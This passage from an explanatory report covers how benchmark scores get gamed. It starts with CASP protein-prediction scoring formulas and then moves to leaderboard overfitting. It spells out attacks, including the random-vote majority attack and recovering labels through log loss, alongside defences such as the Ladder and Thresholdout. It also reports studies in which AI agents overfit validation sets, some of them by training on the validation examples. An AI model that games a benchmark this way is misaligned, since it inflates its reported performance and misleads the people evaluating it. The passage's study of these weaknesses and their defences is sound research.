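which is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.07 for an error of 30°, 0.5 for 90° and 1 for 180°. The backbone score is the average of Γ over φ, ψ and ω. The side-chain score uses the first two side-chain angles and gives less weight to residues on the surface, whose positions the experiment itself often leaves uncertain. It also stops counting the second angle if the first is badly wrong. The torsion-only ranking gives two thirds of the weight to the backbone and one third to the side chains.

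The two best models of target T0981-D5, a 127-residue domain with only a distant template, scored very differently on the old and new measures.

| Measure | A7D | Zhang-Server |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 composite | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Composite without ASE | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| Torsion-only z-score | 1.49 | 0 |
| Backbone torsion error | 0.123 | 0.211 |
| Side-chain torsion error | 0.234 | 0.370 |

The Cα traces were about equally good. Both followed the experimental structure closely in the core and strayed from it on two protruding hairpins. But in the Zhang-Server model, 36 peptide bonds (28%) were twisted by more than 30° or flipped into the *cis* form, 33 side chains (26%) were in arrangements that real proteins almost never adopt, and 65 residues (51%) lay outside the favoured regions of the Ramachandran plot. A7D's model had about as many backbone outliers as the experimental structure.

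The table also shows why the composite did not separate the two models. By the formula, about 0.9 of Zhang-Server's 1.55 points came from its error estimates. The server predicted unusually well where its Cα atoms were wrong, and the composite did not score the bonds between them.

Groups from the Zhang lab ranked first, third and fifth of 99 by the composite score, but in the bottom fifth by torsion angles. Croll and colleagues do not suggest that the lab exploited the formula. A method that focuses on getting the fold right could produce the same result, especially when the ranking does not penalize distorted bonds. Croll and colleagues conclude that assessors could now expect models to get both the fold and the details right, because some groups had shown that they could predict both.

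Neither the composite ranking nor the torsion ranking matched very well with how useful the models were for molecular replacement. Most of the ten groups with the best models for molecular replacement did well on both rankings, but so did many other groups whose models were less useful. Adding torsion angles filled one gap in the scoring, but the score was still not a good substitute for testing the models in molecular replacement.

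### New measures can be tuned too

A ranking based on torsion angles alone could easily have rewarded wrong folds. Croll and colleagues point out that if the real protein is a bundle of helices, a model with one long helix would score almost as well as the correct fold. For a 100-residue protein with four 22-residue helices and three short turns, the long helix would have roughly the right backbone angles for 88 residues. But a superposition could fit only about one of the four helices, which would leave GDT_TS at around 25.

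They therefore proposed a weighted score in which GDT_HA and ASE each count for a quarter, backbone torsions and MolProbity's count of overlapping atoms for an eighth each, and lDDT, CADaa, SphereGrinder and side-chain torsions for a sixteenth each. A7D ranked first on the targets with distant templates by both this formula and the CASP12 composite, so its lead there did not depend on leaving geometry out of the score.

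Torsion angles have an advantage over distance measures where part of a protein is flexible. The crystal structure may show a loop in only one of many possible positions, and a distance measure favors models that happen to match that position. The angles along the loop depend much less on where the whole loop points. However, the experimental angles are less certain than the positions of the Cα atoms, particularly outside helices and strands.

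Teams can tune their models to MolProbity more easily than to any measure that requires the experimental structure, because they can run the program on their own models before the deadline and revise them as often as they like. Read and colleagues report that assessors had known since the eighth round that making a model physically plausible is much easier than improving its fold, and that the two are usually unrelated for models far from the true structure. In the 2018 refinement category, only 7 of 32 groups ranked above a hypothetical competitor who returned every starting model unchanged. A large weight on MolProbity could have rewarded many of the others merely for making their models more physically plausible.

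The refinement formula from CASP12 went to the other extreme:

S = 0.46 z(RMSD) + 0.17 z(GDT_HA) + 0.20 z(SG) + 0.15 z(QCS) + 0.02 z(MolProbity)

Here, lower RMSD and MolProbity values give better z-scores. The assessors ranked models by hand and had a machine-learning program find the weights that best reproduced their rankings. An improvement of one standard deviation in RMSD raised a model's score 23 times as much as the same improvement in MolProbity. If the fitted weights reflect what the experts looked at, they hardly considered fine geometry, so a formula trained on their judgment was bound to give it little weight.

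It is hard to tell whether scoring geometry made teams improve it. Keedy and colleagues had measured it in 2008, but ten years later a leading server still submitted a model with more than a quarter of its peptide bonds distorted. One reason may be that assessors kept changing the mix of measures. They had scored torsion angles in the third, fourth and ninth rounds, but the angles did not become a regular part of the scoring. Croll and colleagues suggest this may be because torsion angles mean little until the fold is mostly right. Geometry was much better by 2024, but AlphaFold2 had since arrived, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the scoring.

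Usefulness in molecular replacement offers a cleaner comparison because assessors made little use of it for years. In 2006, the best predicted model was more useful than the best available template for only 5 of 12 assessment units. In 2018, it was more useful for 26 of 27, even though Croll and colleagues compared the models against stronger templates. Between those years, assessors did not use the measure for template-based models, although they did use it for refinement until 2012. Teams aiming at the usual scores had therefore also produced models that were more useful for a purpose those scores did not measure, which is good evidence that much of the rise in the scores was real.

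### Nine measures in CASP16

In 2020, AlphaFold2 made highly accurate models possible even without a good template. That round's high-accuracy assessors, Pereira and colleagues, therefore looked at targets of every difficulty. They also introduced DipDiff, which compares a model's backbone geometry with that of the available templates. From the next round on, CASP assessed single proteins in one category whether or not a template existed.

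Croll and colleagues had also wanted a version of the molecular replacement score that did not need diffraction data, which are missing for many targets. A score of this kind, reLLG, estimates how useful a model would be and can be calculated for any target. It had a sixth of the total weight in CASP15 and again in CASP16, in 2024, when Yuan and colleagues assessed single proteins. For each assessment unit, usually a domain or several domains together, their formula was

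Z = 1/16 [z(GDC_SC) + z(AL0_P) + z(lDDT) + z(MolProbity)] + 1/8 [z(SG) + z(CADaa)] + 1/6 [z(GDT_HA) + z(QSE) + z(reLLG)]

with MolProbity again reversed so that better geometry raises the total. GDC_SC measures whether side-chain atoms are in the right place after superposition. AL0_P is the percentage of residues that line up with the correct residues of the experimental structure, and QSE is the successor to ASE. A group's final score is the sum over all units, weighted so that every target counts equally.

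| What the measures test | Weight in CASP12 | Weight in CASP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fold | 33% | 23% |
| Local structure | 33% | 31% |
| Side-chain positions, scored separately | None | 6% |
| The team's own error estimates | 33% | 17% |
| Usefulness in molecular replacement | None | 17% |
| Physical plausibility | None | 6% |

The stated reason for using a composite score was that some models capture the overall fold but fail in other respects. Yuan and colleagues chose the nine measures after studying which of the standard ones were correlated. They set the weights partly by precedent and partly by their own view of what mattered.

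The weights made little difference. Removing any one measure left a very similar ranking, with largely the same groups at the top, because most of the measures are highly correlated. The result therefore looks robust to arbitrary choices of weight, such as an eighth rather than a sixth. But a group that has learned to do well on one of these measures will usually do well on the others, so adding more of the same kind provides little extra protection against tuning.

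MolProbity was the exception. Giving it more weight changed the ranking significantly because it does not correlate with similarity to the experimental structure and the groups differed greatly on it. The winners typically excelled on GDT_HA and reLLG but often scored lower on MolProbity, which suggests that their models broke more physical rules. Yuan and colleagues urged teams to pay more attention to these rules, but gave MolProbity only a sixteenth of the weight so that it would not dominate the ranking. At that weight, a group one standard deviation below average on MolProbity can make up the loss by gaining three eighths of a standard deviation on GDT_HA.

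Their caution is defensible, because a heavy MolProbity weight might favour models that are more regular than the protein. It could also penalize a correct model for reproducing an unusual feature. The experimental structures had MolProbity scores no better than those of the top 10% of models, and they had more unusual backbone angles. Some of these irregularities are probably real features of the protein. In two parts of target T1228, for example, the helices were slightly bent, but most groups predicted longer, straighter ones.

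Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the leaders were doing well only on superposition scores. They ranked groups by the share of side-chain angles within 40° of the true value, a measure that does not depend on superposition. The top groups stayed largely the same, although the differences between them were small. This result is more reassuring than the one in 2018, when the leading lab fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom fifth.

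### Changing the task

A better scoring formula is of little use when nearly every team solves the problem, so after 2020 CASP began to change the tasks it set. For the fifteenth round it dropped the categories for refinement, for predicting contacts between residues, and for estimating the accuracy of other teams' single-protein models. It added pilot categories for RNA, for proteins bound to small molecules, and for molecules that take more than one shape.

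The sixteenth round made the usual task harder in one way and easier in two others. Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and in earlier rounds teams were told the stoichiometry, or how many copies of each chain a complex contains. In Phase 0 they had to work it out themselves. *StoPred*, which describes a program for predicting stoichiometry, counts 28 complexes in this phase and notes that the phase closely resembles real research, where the composition is not always known. Phase 1 supplied the stoichiometry, as in earlier rounds.

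In one Phase 0 target, a protease from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, the KiharaLab group guessed that the complex had twelve copies of the protein instead of six. In its model, neighbouring chains swapped parts, which also gave each chain the wrong shape. Once the group knew the right number, it chose a model with the correct chain shape. This weakness would not have shown up if the group had been given the stoichiometry from the start.

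In Phase 2, the organizers gave every team a large set of models, usually 8,040 per target, generated by the program MassiveFold. Teams that sampled huge numbers of AlphaFold models had done well in 2022, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes the phase as a way to open this approach to groups with few computing resources. Yuan and colleagues say the phase was also meant to encourage better methods for choosing among models.

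The last addition, "model 6", was an optional extra submission. Most programs start from an alignment of the target's sequence with related sequences, and some teams owed their success to better alignments. Every team that submitted a model 6 had to use the same alignment, supplied by the organizers, so comparing two teams' sixth models would show which had the better prediction program.

None of the three experiments worked quite as planned. In Phase 0, several groups that had not used AlphaFold 3 came out ahead on single chains. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the daily job limit on AlphaFold 3's public server held back the eventual winners, and that they caught up when later phases gave them more time. The extra time also spoiled Phase 2, because strong teams could keep generating their own models instead of choosing from the supplied set. More than 60% of the leading groups improved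 between Phases 1 and 2, but how much of that came from better selection is unknown. A cleaner test would have teams pick their five best models from a fixed set. CASP16's separate contest in judging model accuracy included such a task, called QMODE3 (Fadini, 2025, *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16*).

Model 6 failed because it did not count toward the main ranking. Few groups submitted one, and those that did skipped many targets, leaving too little data for firm conclusions. Yuan and colleagues proposed counting a team's sixth model if it was the team's best. This would award points for work the organizers want done, making use of the same focus on points that had led teams to leave the error estimates blank in the refinement category.

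For the seventeenth round, in 2026, CASP went much further in this direction. Its stated goal was breakthroughs in areas where deep learning had not yet produced them, after results in 2024 suggested a plateau. It asked for structures of antibodies and other immune proteins bound to their targets, of proteins bound to small molecules, and of RNA and DNA. Among ordinary proteins, it concentrated on those embedded in membranes, those with few known relatives, and very large ones. The organizers also adopted Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that predicting without stoichiometry should become a core part of CASP. They first released every protein target without stoichiometry, then released the complexes again with it. CASP lists 31 protein targets in the first release and 19 in the second.

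Harder tasks give better methods room to show an advantage, and experience of what scores well on single proteins may be less useful in a new category. But this protection against metric gaming is partly temporary, because new categories soon acquire standard measures too. In 2022 each assessment team tried its own software and scores for the pilot categories. CASP added the teams' recommendations to its own system in time for the next round, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. This saved the 2024 assessors much work but also gave entrants a more settled set of scores to aim at.

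### Keeping the rounds comparable

Every change in scoring makes it harder to compare one round with the next. If a group rises from tenth to second in the same round that the formula changes, its method may have improved or the new formula may suit it better. In 2026 CASP let its assessors add any metrics they considered appropriate. CASP also has a rule that assessors apply the previous round's criteria where possible, which is meant to let readers see how such changes affected the results.

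Croll and colleagues took a similar approach in 2018, when they ranked the groups by the CASP12 formula and presented their torsion scores alongside it. Scoring the same models both ways exposed the Zhang lab's problem. If they had replaced the old formula, the lab's low position might have been mistaken for one year's poor performance.

Keeping an old measure, such as GDT_HA, also lets assessors tell progress from a change in the targets. The highest average GDT_HA of any group rose from 71.6 in 2022 to 77.4 in 2024. Yuan and colleagues compared this rise with that of ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold2 that had changed little between the rounds. ColabFold's average rose even more, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the targets had probably become easier. When they matched targets of similar difficulty from the two rounds, the best models averaged 80.80 in 2022 and 81.01 in 2024, a difference that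 chance could easily explain.

Even when assessors keep reporting the old metric, its scores can drift because of how CASP divides large proteins into scoring units. Assessors decide where to divide them partly by how well the entrants did. If most groups correctly predict how two domains fit together, the assessors may score the pair as one unit. In 2024, 50 of the 63 to 68 pairs of touching domains fell within a single unit. Larger units are harder to score well on, so better predictions can lead to a stricter test. Croll and colleagues warn that this may hide some of the improvement.

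The first news of the CASP17 results came from the winners' side. Using information from the supercomputing centre, 毛 and 杨 reported that the Nankai–Tianjin team's first places included single proteins, by both a composite score and overall structural accuracy; stoichiometry prediction; and immune complexes, both in the initial stage and in the two stages combined. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and then selects among the candidate structures, the skill that Phase 2 had been meant to encourage. The article gives ranks without scores or formulas, so it shows how the team did against its rivals in 2026 but not whether predictions were better than in 2024.

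## How repeated feedback overfits a public leaderboard

On a public leaderboard, unlike in CASP, an entrant can repeatedly change a program and rescore it on the same items. How far the scores can differ from the program's true performance depends mainly on the number of test items (n), the number of entries (k), and how much information each score gives.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of test items an entry gets right, and the test items are a random sample. An entry's true accuracy is the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. If the entrant chose the entry without any information about the test labels, its score behaves like the result of n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often such a result lands far from the truth. For k entries fixed in advance, Blum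 and Hardt give the limit as

Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The factor k comes from adding up the chances of a large error in each entry. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the worst error is at most

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The limit on error grows slowly with the number of entries, k, because k is inside a logarithm. With 4,000 test items and a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, it is 2.1 percentage points for one entry, 3.5 for 400 entries and 4.2 for 40,000.

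The calculation fails for adaptive submissions. When an entrant uses earlier scores to choose an entry, that entry depends on the test labels, so its score no longer behaves like a series of independent tosses. The error can then grow like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt show this with an entrant who knows nothing about the problem. Each item has one of two equally common labels, and the entrant proceeds as follows:

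1. Submit k lists of labels, tossing a fair coin for every item in every list.
2. Look up the score of each list.
3. Reverse all the labels in any list that scored below one half, so that a list with 49% right becomes a list with 51% right.
4. For each item, choose the label that most of the lists now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) instead flips the labels in those lists to use every score.

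A random list gets n/2 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. After step 3, every list gets at least half the items right. A normally distributed score is, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the lists now average about 0.4√n right answers above n/2. With 4,000 items, the average rises from 2,000 right answers to about 2,025, or 50.6%.

Now consider the vote on a single item. Each list gives the right label with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The number of right votes therefore averages k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if this number is above k/2, and the average is 0.8·√(k/n) standard deviations above it. This gives

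expected public accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 · √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

With 4,000 items and 400 lists, the right label gets an average of 202.5 votes out of 400, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right on about 60% of the public items. On new items, the majority vote is still only 50% accurate.

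| Random lists submitted (n = 4,000) | Best single list, public accuracy | Majority vote, public accuracy | Majority vote, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.6% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of lists roughly doubles the vote's lead over 50%. Keeping only the best single list relies on luck and gains far less. An entrant using this method would need around 10³⁶ random lists to find one that scored 60%.

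In Zheng's simulation on 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% the formula gives. Throwing away the low-scoring lists, as Blum and Hardt do, weakens the attack, but with 400 lists and 4,000 items, the vote would still reach about 57%.

Only the final entry is adaptive. The entrant could have written the 400 random lists before the contest opened, and their scores are all within the ordinary margin of error. The overfitting occurs when the entrant combines the lists into the final entry.

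The entrant doesn't need to know which items count toward the public score. Blum and Hardt simulated a test set of 12,000 items, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score. The vote scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000, so a private leaderboard would have revealed the overfitting.

A conscientious analyst can overfit a holdout set (data set aside for testing) by using it to check which variables to keep. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout, though no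 classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Because the holdout had been used to choose the variables, it could no longer provide an independent test of the classifier.

### How a precise score reveals the labels

An accuracy score shows how many of an entrant's answers were right but not which ones. Some other scores contain much more information. One is log loss, which many Kaggle contests use when entrants submit probabilities instead of labels. For each item, the scoring program calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the true label. The score is the average over all items, and lower is better.

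An entrant can choose the probabilities so that each possible set of labels gives a different score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) illustrates this with two items that each have three possible labels.

| True label | Amount item 1 adds | Amount item 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | about 0.70 | about 0.02 |

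If the reported average is 3, the two amounts must add up to 6. Only 2 + 4 does, so a competitor can tell from this one score that item 1 has the first label and item 2 the second.

The same trick works on a larger test set, a few items at a time. For items already solved, the entrant gives the true label almost all the probability, so they add almost nothing to the loss. For items left for later, the entrant gives every label the same probability, so they add a known amount. Subtracting that amount leaves the loss on the items being probed.

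The number of items an entrant can investigate at once depends on the precision of the score. Six items with three possible labels each have 729 combinations, and the score must be precise enough to tell them apart. In one of Whitehill's four-item examples, two combinations gave losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488. Both round to 1.185, so an entrant who saw only three decimal places could not have told which combination was correct.

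Whitehill used the method in the first stage of a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. The test set had 512 images in three categories, and contestants could submit five times a day. After 98 submissions, which the limit allows in 20 days, Whitehill had every label and a log loss of 0.00000. The score tied for the top and was listed fourth out of 848, though Whitehill had not trained a model on the images.

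In the second stage the organizers added new images, and the original 512 became a quarter of a larger test set. The public leaderboard still used only the original images, so the perfect score remained there for about two weeks. When the final ranking used the whole set, Whitehill fell to 225th. That was still ahead of almost three quarters of the field, because the images with stolen labels counted toward the final score. Whitehill recommends basing final rankings only on items for which entrants never received scores.

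### Submission limits and rounding

A submission limit works by reducing k, the number of entries. Since the error from the random vote grows with √k, halving it requires cutting the number of entries to a quarter. With 4,000 public items, a limit of 25 entries keeps the vote's score to about 52.5%. But the limit also takes away most of honest entrants' chances to find out what works, and a dishonest entrant can get around it with extra accounts.

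Rounding has to be very coarse to stop the random-vote attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the published scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle's usual rounding, to 0.00001, makes no practical difference. A leaderboard coarse enough to stop the attack would also show many leading teams as tied.

Rounding is more effective against attacks on log loss. Whitehill's closest two combinations of six labels differed by 0.00152 in average loss over the six items, but by only about 0.00002 in the score for all 512. With one fewer decimal place in the reported score, Whitehill would have had to work out fewer labels at a time and make more submissions.

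Publishing ranks without scores can also reveal the correct labels, as Zheng shows. An entrant with two accounts can submit lists that differ in one label. If the ranking is exact, the account with the right label ranks higher. The entrant can repeat this for each item until every label is right.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when an entry is clearly better than the best one before it. They describe it in terms of loss, such as the share of wrong answers. The organizer chooses a step size η, and the program then does the following for each entry:

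1. Calculate the entry's loss on the public test items.
2. If the loss is lower than the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If η = 0.01 and the displayed best is 0.30, an entry with a loss of 0.295 would leave the display unchanged, while one with a loss of 0.284 would change it to 0.28.

The entrant then sees very few different things. The displayed loss starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least about η each time, so it can change only about 1/η times. Everything the entrant has seen amounts to a list of when those changes occurred and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt count the possible lists. For any one list, the entrant's next entry is fixed in advance as far as the test labels are concerned, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. They then add up the chances of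 failure over all the lists. The chance that the displayed best after t entries differs from the best true loss by more than ε + η is at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4t/η) + 1 )

A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more possible lists. With the best choice of η, the error is at most of order

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The Ladder's error bound again depends on the number of entries only through a logarithm, even when an entrant tries to cheat. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even with entries fixed in advance. The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than this limit, so a better one might be possible.

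The Ladder achieves this by giving an accurate score only for the best entry so far, which is easier than scoring every entry accurately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptive entries.

The Ladder's displayed score rarely changes during the random vote attack. Even if no margin were required, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record on average, so the attacker has few useful lists to combine. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder's score stayed within the error expected from the best of k random lists.

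The guarantee is much weaker than the simulation suggests. For 4,000 items and 400 entries, the formula gives an error bound of about 15 percentage points before any constant factor, while the random vote gains only ten points on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's theoretical advantage appears when the number of entries is much larger. Zheng estimates that guaranteeing a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 test items, and a precision of 0.01 about a million. Zheng also shows that if one person has M accounts, the error bound grows with the cube root of M. If that person uses a new account for every entry, the Ladder is no different from an ordinary leaderboard.

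Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. When they ran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, the rankings barely changed, so honest entrants would have lost little.

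Zheng found a way to beat the automatic margin. The attacker submits a list with equal numbers of ones and zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero. If both labels were wrong before, the loss falls by 2/n. Because the two lists are nearly identical, s is tiny and the required margin is only about 1.4/n. The leaderboard therefore shows the improvement, and the attacker can keep the swap and try another pair. A fixed step such as 0.01 would hide an improvement this small.

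### When the test set is small

In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a more serious weakness in a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. Several of them organize DREAM challenges, biomedical contests where patient data may be scarce and impossible to collect again.

Their attacker tries to predict a number from 1,000 variables, none of which is related to it. The attacker submits 1,000 simple models, one per variable, and notes which was the last to improve the displayed score. The attacker keeps that model's variable, which happens to fit the public test items, then tries adding each remaining variable in turn and again keeps the one that produced the last improvement.

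The researchers tested this on 120 simulated cases, with about 40 on the public leaderboard. After ten rounds the public error was about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. On the final test set the expected error was still about 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so even a generous submission limit would have stopped this version of the attack.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy, LadderBoot, adds randomness to the displayed score. The program draws a new sample from the public test items, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculates the score on that sample. It repeats this b times and displays the average. The variation was large enough to hide which variable had caused an improvement when b was 10, but not when it was 100 or 1,000. Honest entrants also see the noisier score. An attacker can average out the noise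 by submitting the same model many times, so the researchers recommend rejecting repeated entries and keeping some limit on submissions.

They suggest that an organizer who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot. These numbers illustrate the possible benefit and are not measured safe limits. The researchers say that how many submissions such a contest can safely allow is still an open theoretical question.

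### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a different defence, called Thresholdout, for an analyst who wants to check many results against the same holdout. The program has both the training set and the holdout, while the analyst sees only the training set. When the analyst asks for, say, the accuracy of a model, the program does the following:

1. Calculate the accuracy on both sets.
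2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, return the training figure.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout figure with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot learn exactly where a result falls relative to it. If a model does about as well on the holdout as in training, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout item would hardly change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and cannot tailor a model to them.

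If m is the number of questions, B the budget and τ the permitted error, the number of holdout items required grows roughly like

(log m / τ²) · √B

With Thresholdout, the analyst can ask a very large number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting. In the noise experiment above, Thresholdout prevented overfitting and reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

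The proof requires far more data than the experiments used. With the theorem's constants, guaranteeing an error below five percentage points for 400 questions, with 95% confidence, would take more than six million holdout items even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and in the experiments they chose a smaller threshold that worked in practice. A contest would also have to decide what to do when the budget runs out, since a leaderboard is of little use if it stops returning scores halfway through.

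### Worst cases and leaderboards with many scores

The error bounds for the Ladder and the reusable holdout apply to every possible entrant, including one who is trying to extract the labels. The √(k/n) error is a worst case in a different sense, because it comes from the random vote, which is designed to produce it. Ordinary entrants may produce far smaller errors, and several studies of real test sets have found much less overfitting than the theory allows.

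Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. Entrants who ignore small score changes and act only when a new version clearly beats their best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm themselves. But this explanation assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means.

Many newer leaderboards for AI models report separate scores for several tasks, which users may weight differently. If three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks, each is best under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that reporting several scores for users to weight can remove most of the Ladder's advantage. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows only like log k, where k is the number of entries. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of test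 items needed grows like √k. An increase from 100 to 10,000 entries doubles the number needed under log k growth and multiplies it by ten under √k growth.

They also tried an attack on saved results from four collections of language-model tests, each with five to ten scores. Their entries were random routers, which send each question to one of two existing models. As in the random vote, the final entry combined the routers that had done well. One form of feedback showed the overall score only when a router set a new record. The other showed all the task scores of any router that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task.

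The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% with overall scores, averaged over the four collections. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one collection and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a normal entrant would make. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development.

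Even the 49% figure shows that displaying only records is not enough without a suitable margin. On one collection, requiring each new record to beat the last by at least half a percentage point reduced false winners from 56% to 8% when the feedback was the overall score. When the feedback was task scores, the rate was still 67% with the same margin. Larger margins reduced it further, but they can hide real improvements.

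### Automated agents

An AI agent can propose and test changes to a program hundreds of times without human help, which makes a large k easy to reach. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this leads to overfitting. They had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds, while reusing a single validation set for feedback. Scores on the validation set and on a separate holdout stayed close throughout.

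They then replaced the numerical score with a single bit indicating whether a model had beaten the agent's previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets. The score was apparently useful mainly for showing whether a change had helped, and an organizer can provide that information while revealing much less about the labels.

The researchers' explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. They asked one agent to summarize another's method in 32 tokens (roughly words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a third agent that could not see the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A summary that short could not describe a method tailored to thousands of individual labels, so the methods it can describe have little room to overfit.

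The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their holdout score. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. This deliberately extreme test is stronger evidence of the danger of exposing test items than of the danger of repeatedly reporting scores. The results with ordinary feedback come from fairly large validation sets, with at least 5,000 items each.

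Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found more errors when they looked at individual changes. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, over 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Several common methods for choosing changes reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 test items throughout. In the worst case, 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve the program's performance on separate data.

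Under the paper's own method, REUSE, the language model learns only which change was accepted, if any. REUSE requires stronger evidence as the number of possible feedback histories grows, because it divides its permitted chance of error among all of them, and among all the rounds and candidates. By round 200, after three accepted changes, there are about 660 million possible histories. REUSE accepted no false improvements in 60 runs.

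The false improvements did little harm to the final program. With 2,000 test items, accepting the best-scoring change in each round improved true accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The reused test set overstated the simpler method's total gain by only 0.43 points. That method was good enough here for producing a better program, and REUSE matters more when someone needs to know whether each change was a real improvement.

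The alternative is to stop reusing the test items. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent must freeze each proposed update before anyone collects a fresh sample to test it. The ordinary bound applies again because each update cannot depend on the sample used to test it, but every update needs new data.

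## How much overfitting real test sets show

In the worst case, the error on a reused test set grows like √(k/n), fast enough to make a popular test set useless within a few years. In 2019, two overlapping groups of researchers checked how much overfitting had occurred in practice. One compared public and private scores on Kaggle, and the other rebuilt two famous image tests. Both found far less overfitting than the worst case allows. Their results describe machine learning in the 2010s, before the leading systems were language models trained on web text, which can include the test itself.

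### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Every Kaggle entry gets one score on the public items and another on the private ones. If the host splits the items at random, the only systematic difference between the two sets is that entrants received feedback on the public one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Accuracy was the metric in 34 of them, and the rest used one of four others, such as log loss.

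For each accuracy contest, the researchers averaged the public score minus the private score over all entries. In 29 of the 34 contests, the average was within about two percentage points of zero, and the private scores were higher about as often as they were lower. Widespread overfitting would have pushed most averages above zero.

An average over all entries includes many first attempts, so it could hide overfitting among the leaders. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of entries by public score. Of the four contests scored by accuracy that had the most entries, two showed almost no gap. In a contest about insurance purchases, the top entries' private scores were about one point lower than their public scores, and in a speech recognition contest their private scores were slightly higher. The one-point drop is not necessarily due to adaptive submissions, because choosing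 entries by their public score favours those that were lucky on the public items.

The insurance contest had 24,532 entries and 59,657 public items. On a two-label problem of that size, one person submitting that many random lists of labels could raise the public score from 50% to about 70%. The observed gap was only about a twentieth as large as that increase, although some of the difference is expected because no single team made all the entries.

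The researchers also calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce gaps as large as those they saw. In most of the four contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first entries, which is the pattern adaptive submissions would produce. However, the calculation treats each entry as if it had its own random split, although all entries shared one. It also detects tiny differences when test sets are this large. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change which methods looked good.

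### The exceptions

Five accuracy contests had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues read the contest descriptions and forums and found a likely cause for each.

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling text from non-text | 90 | 210 | Very small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Very small test set |
| Sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Very small test set |
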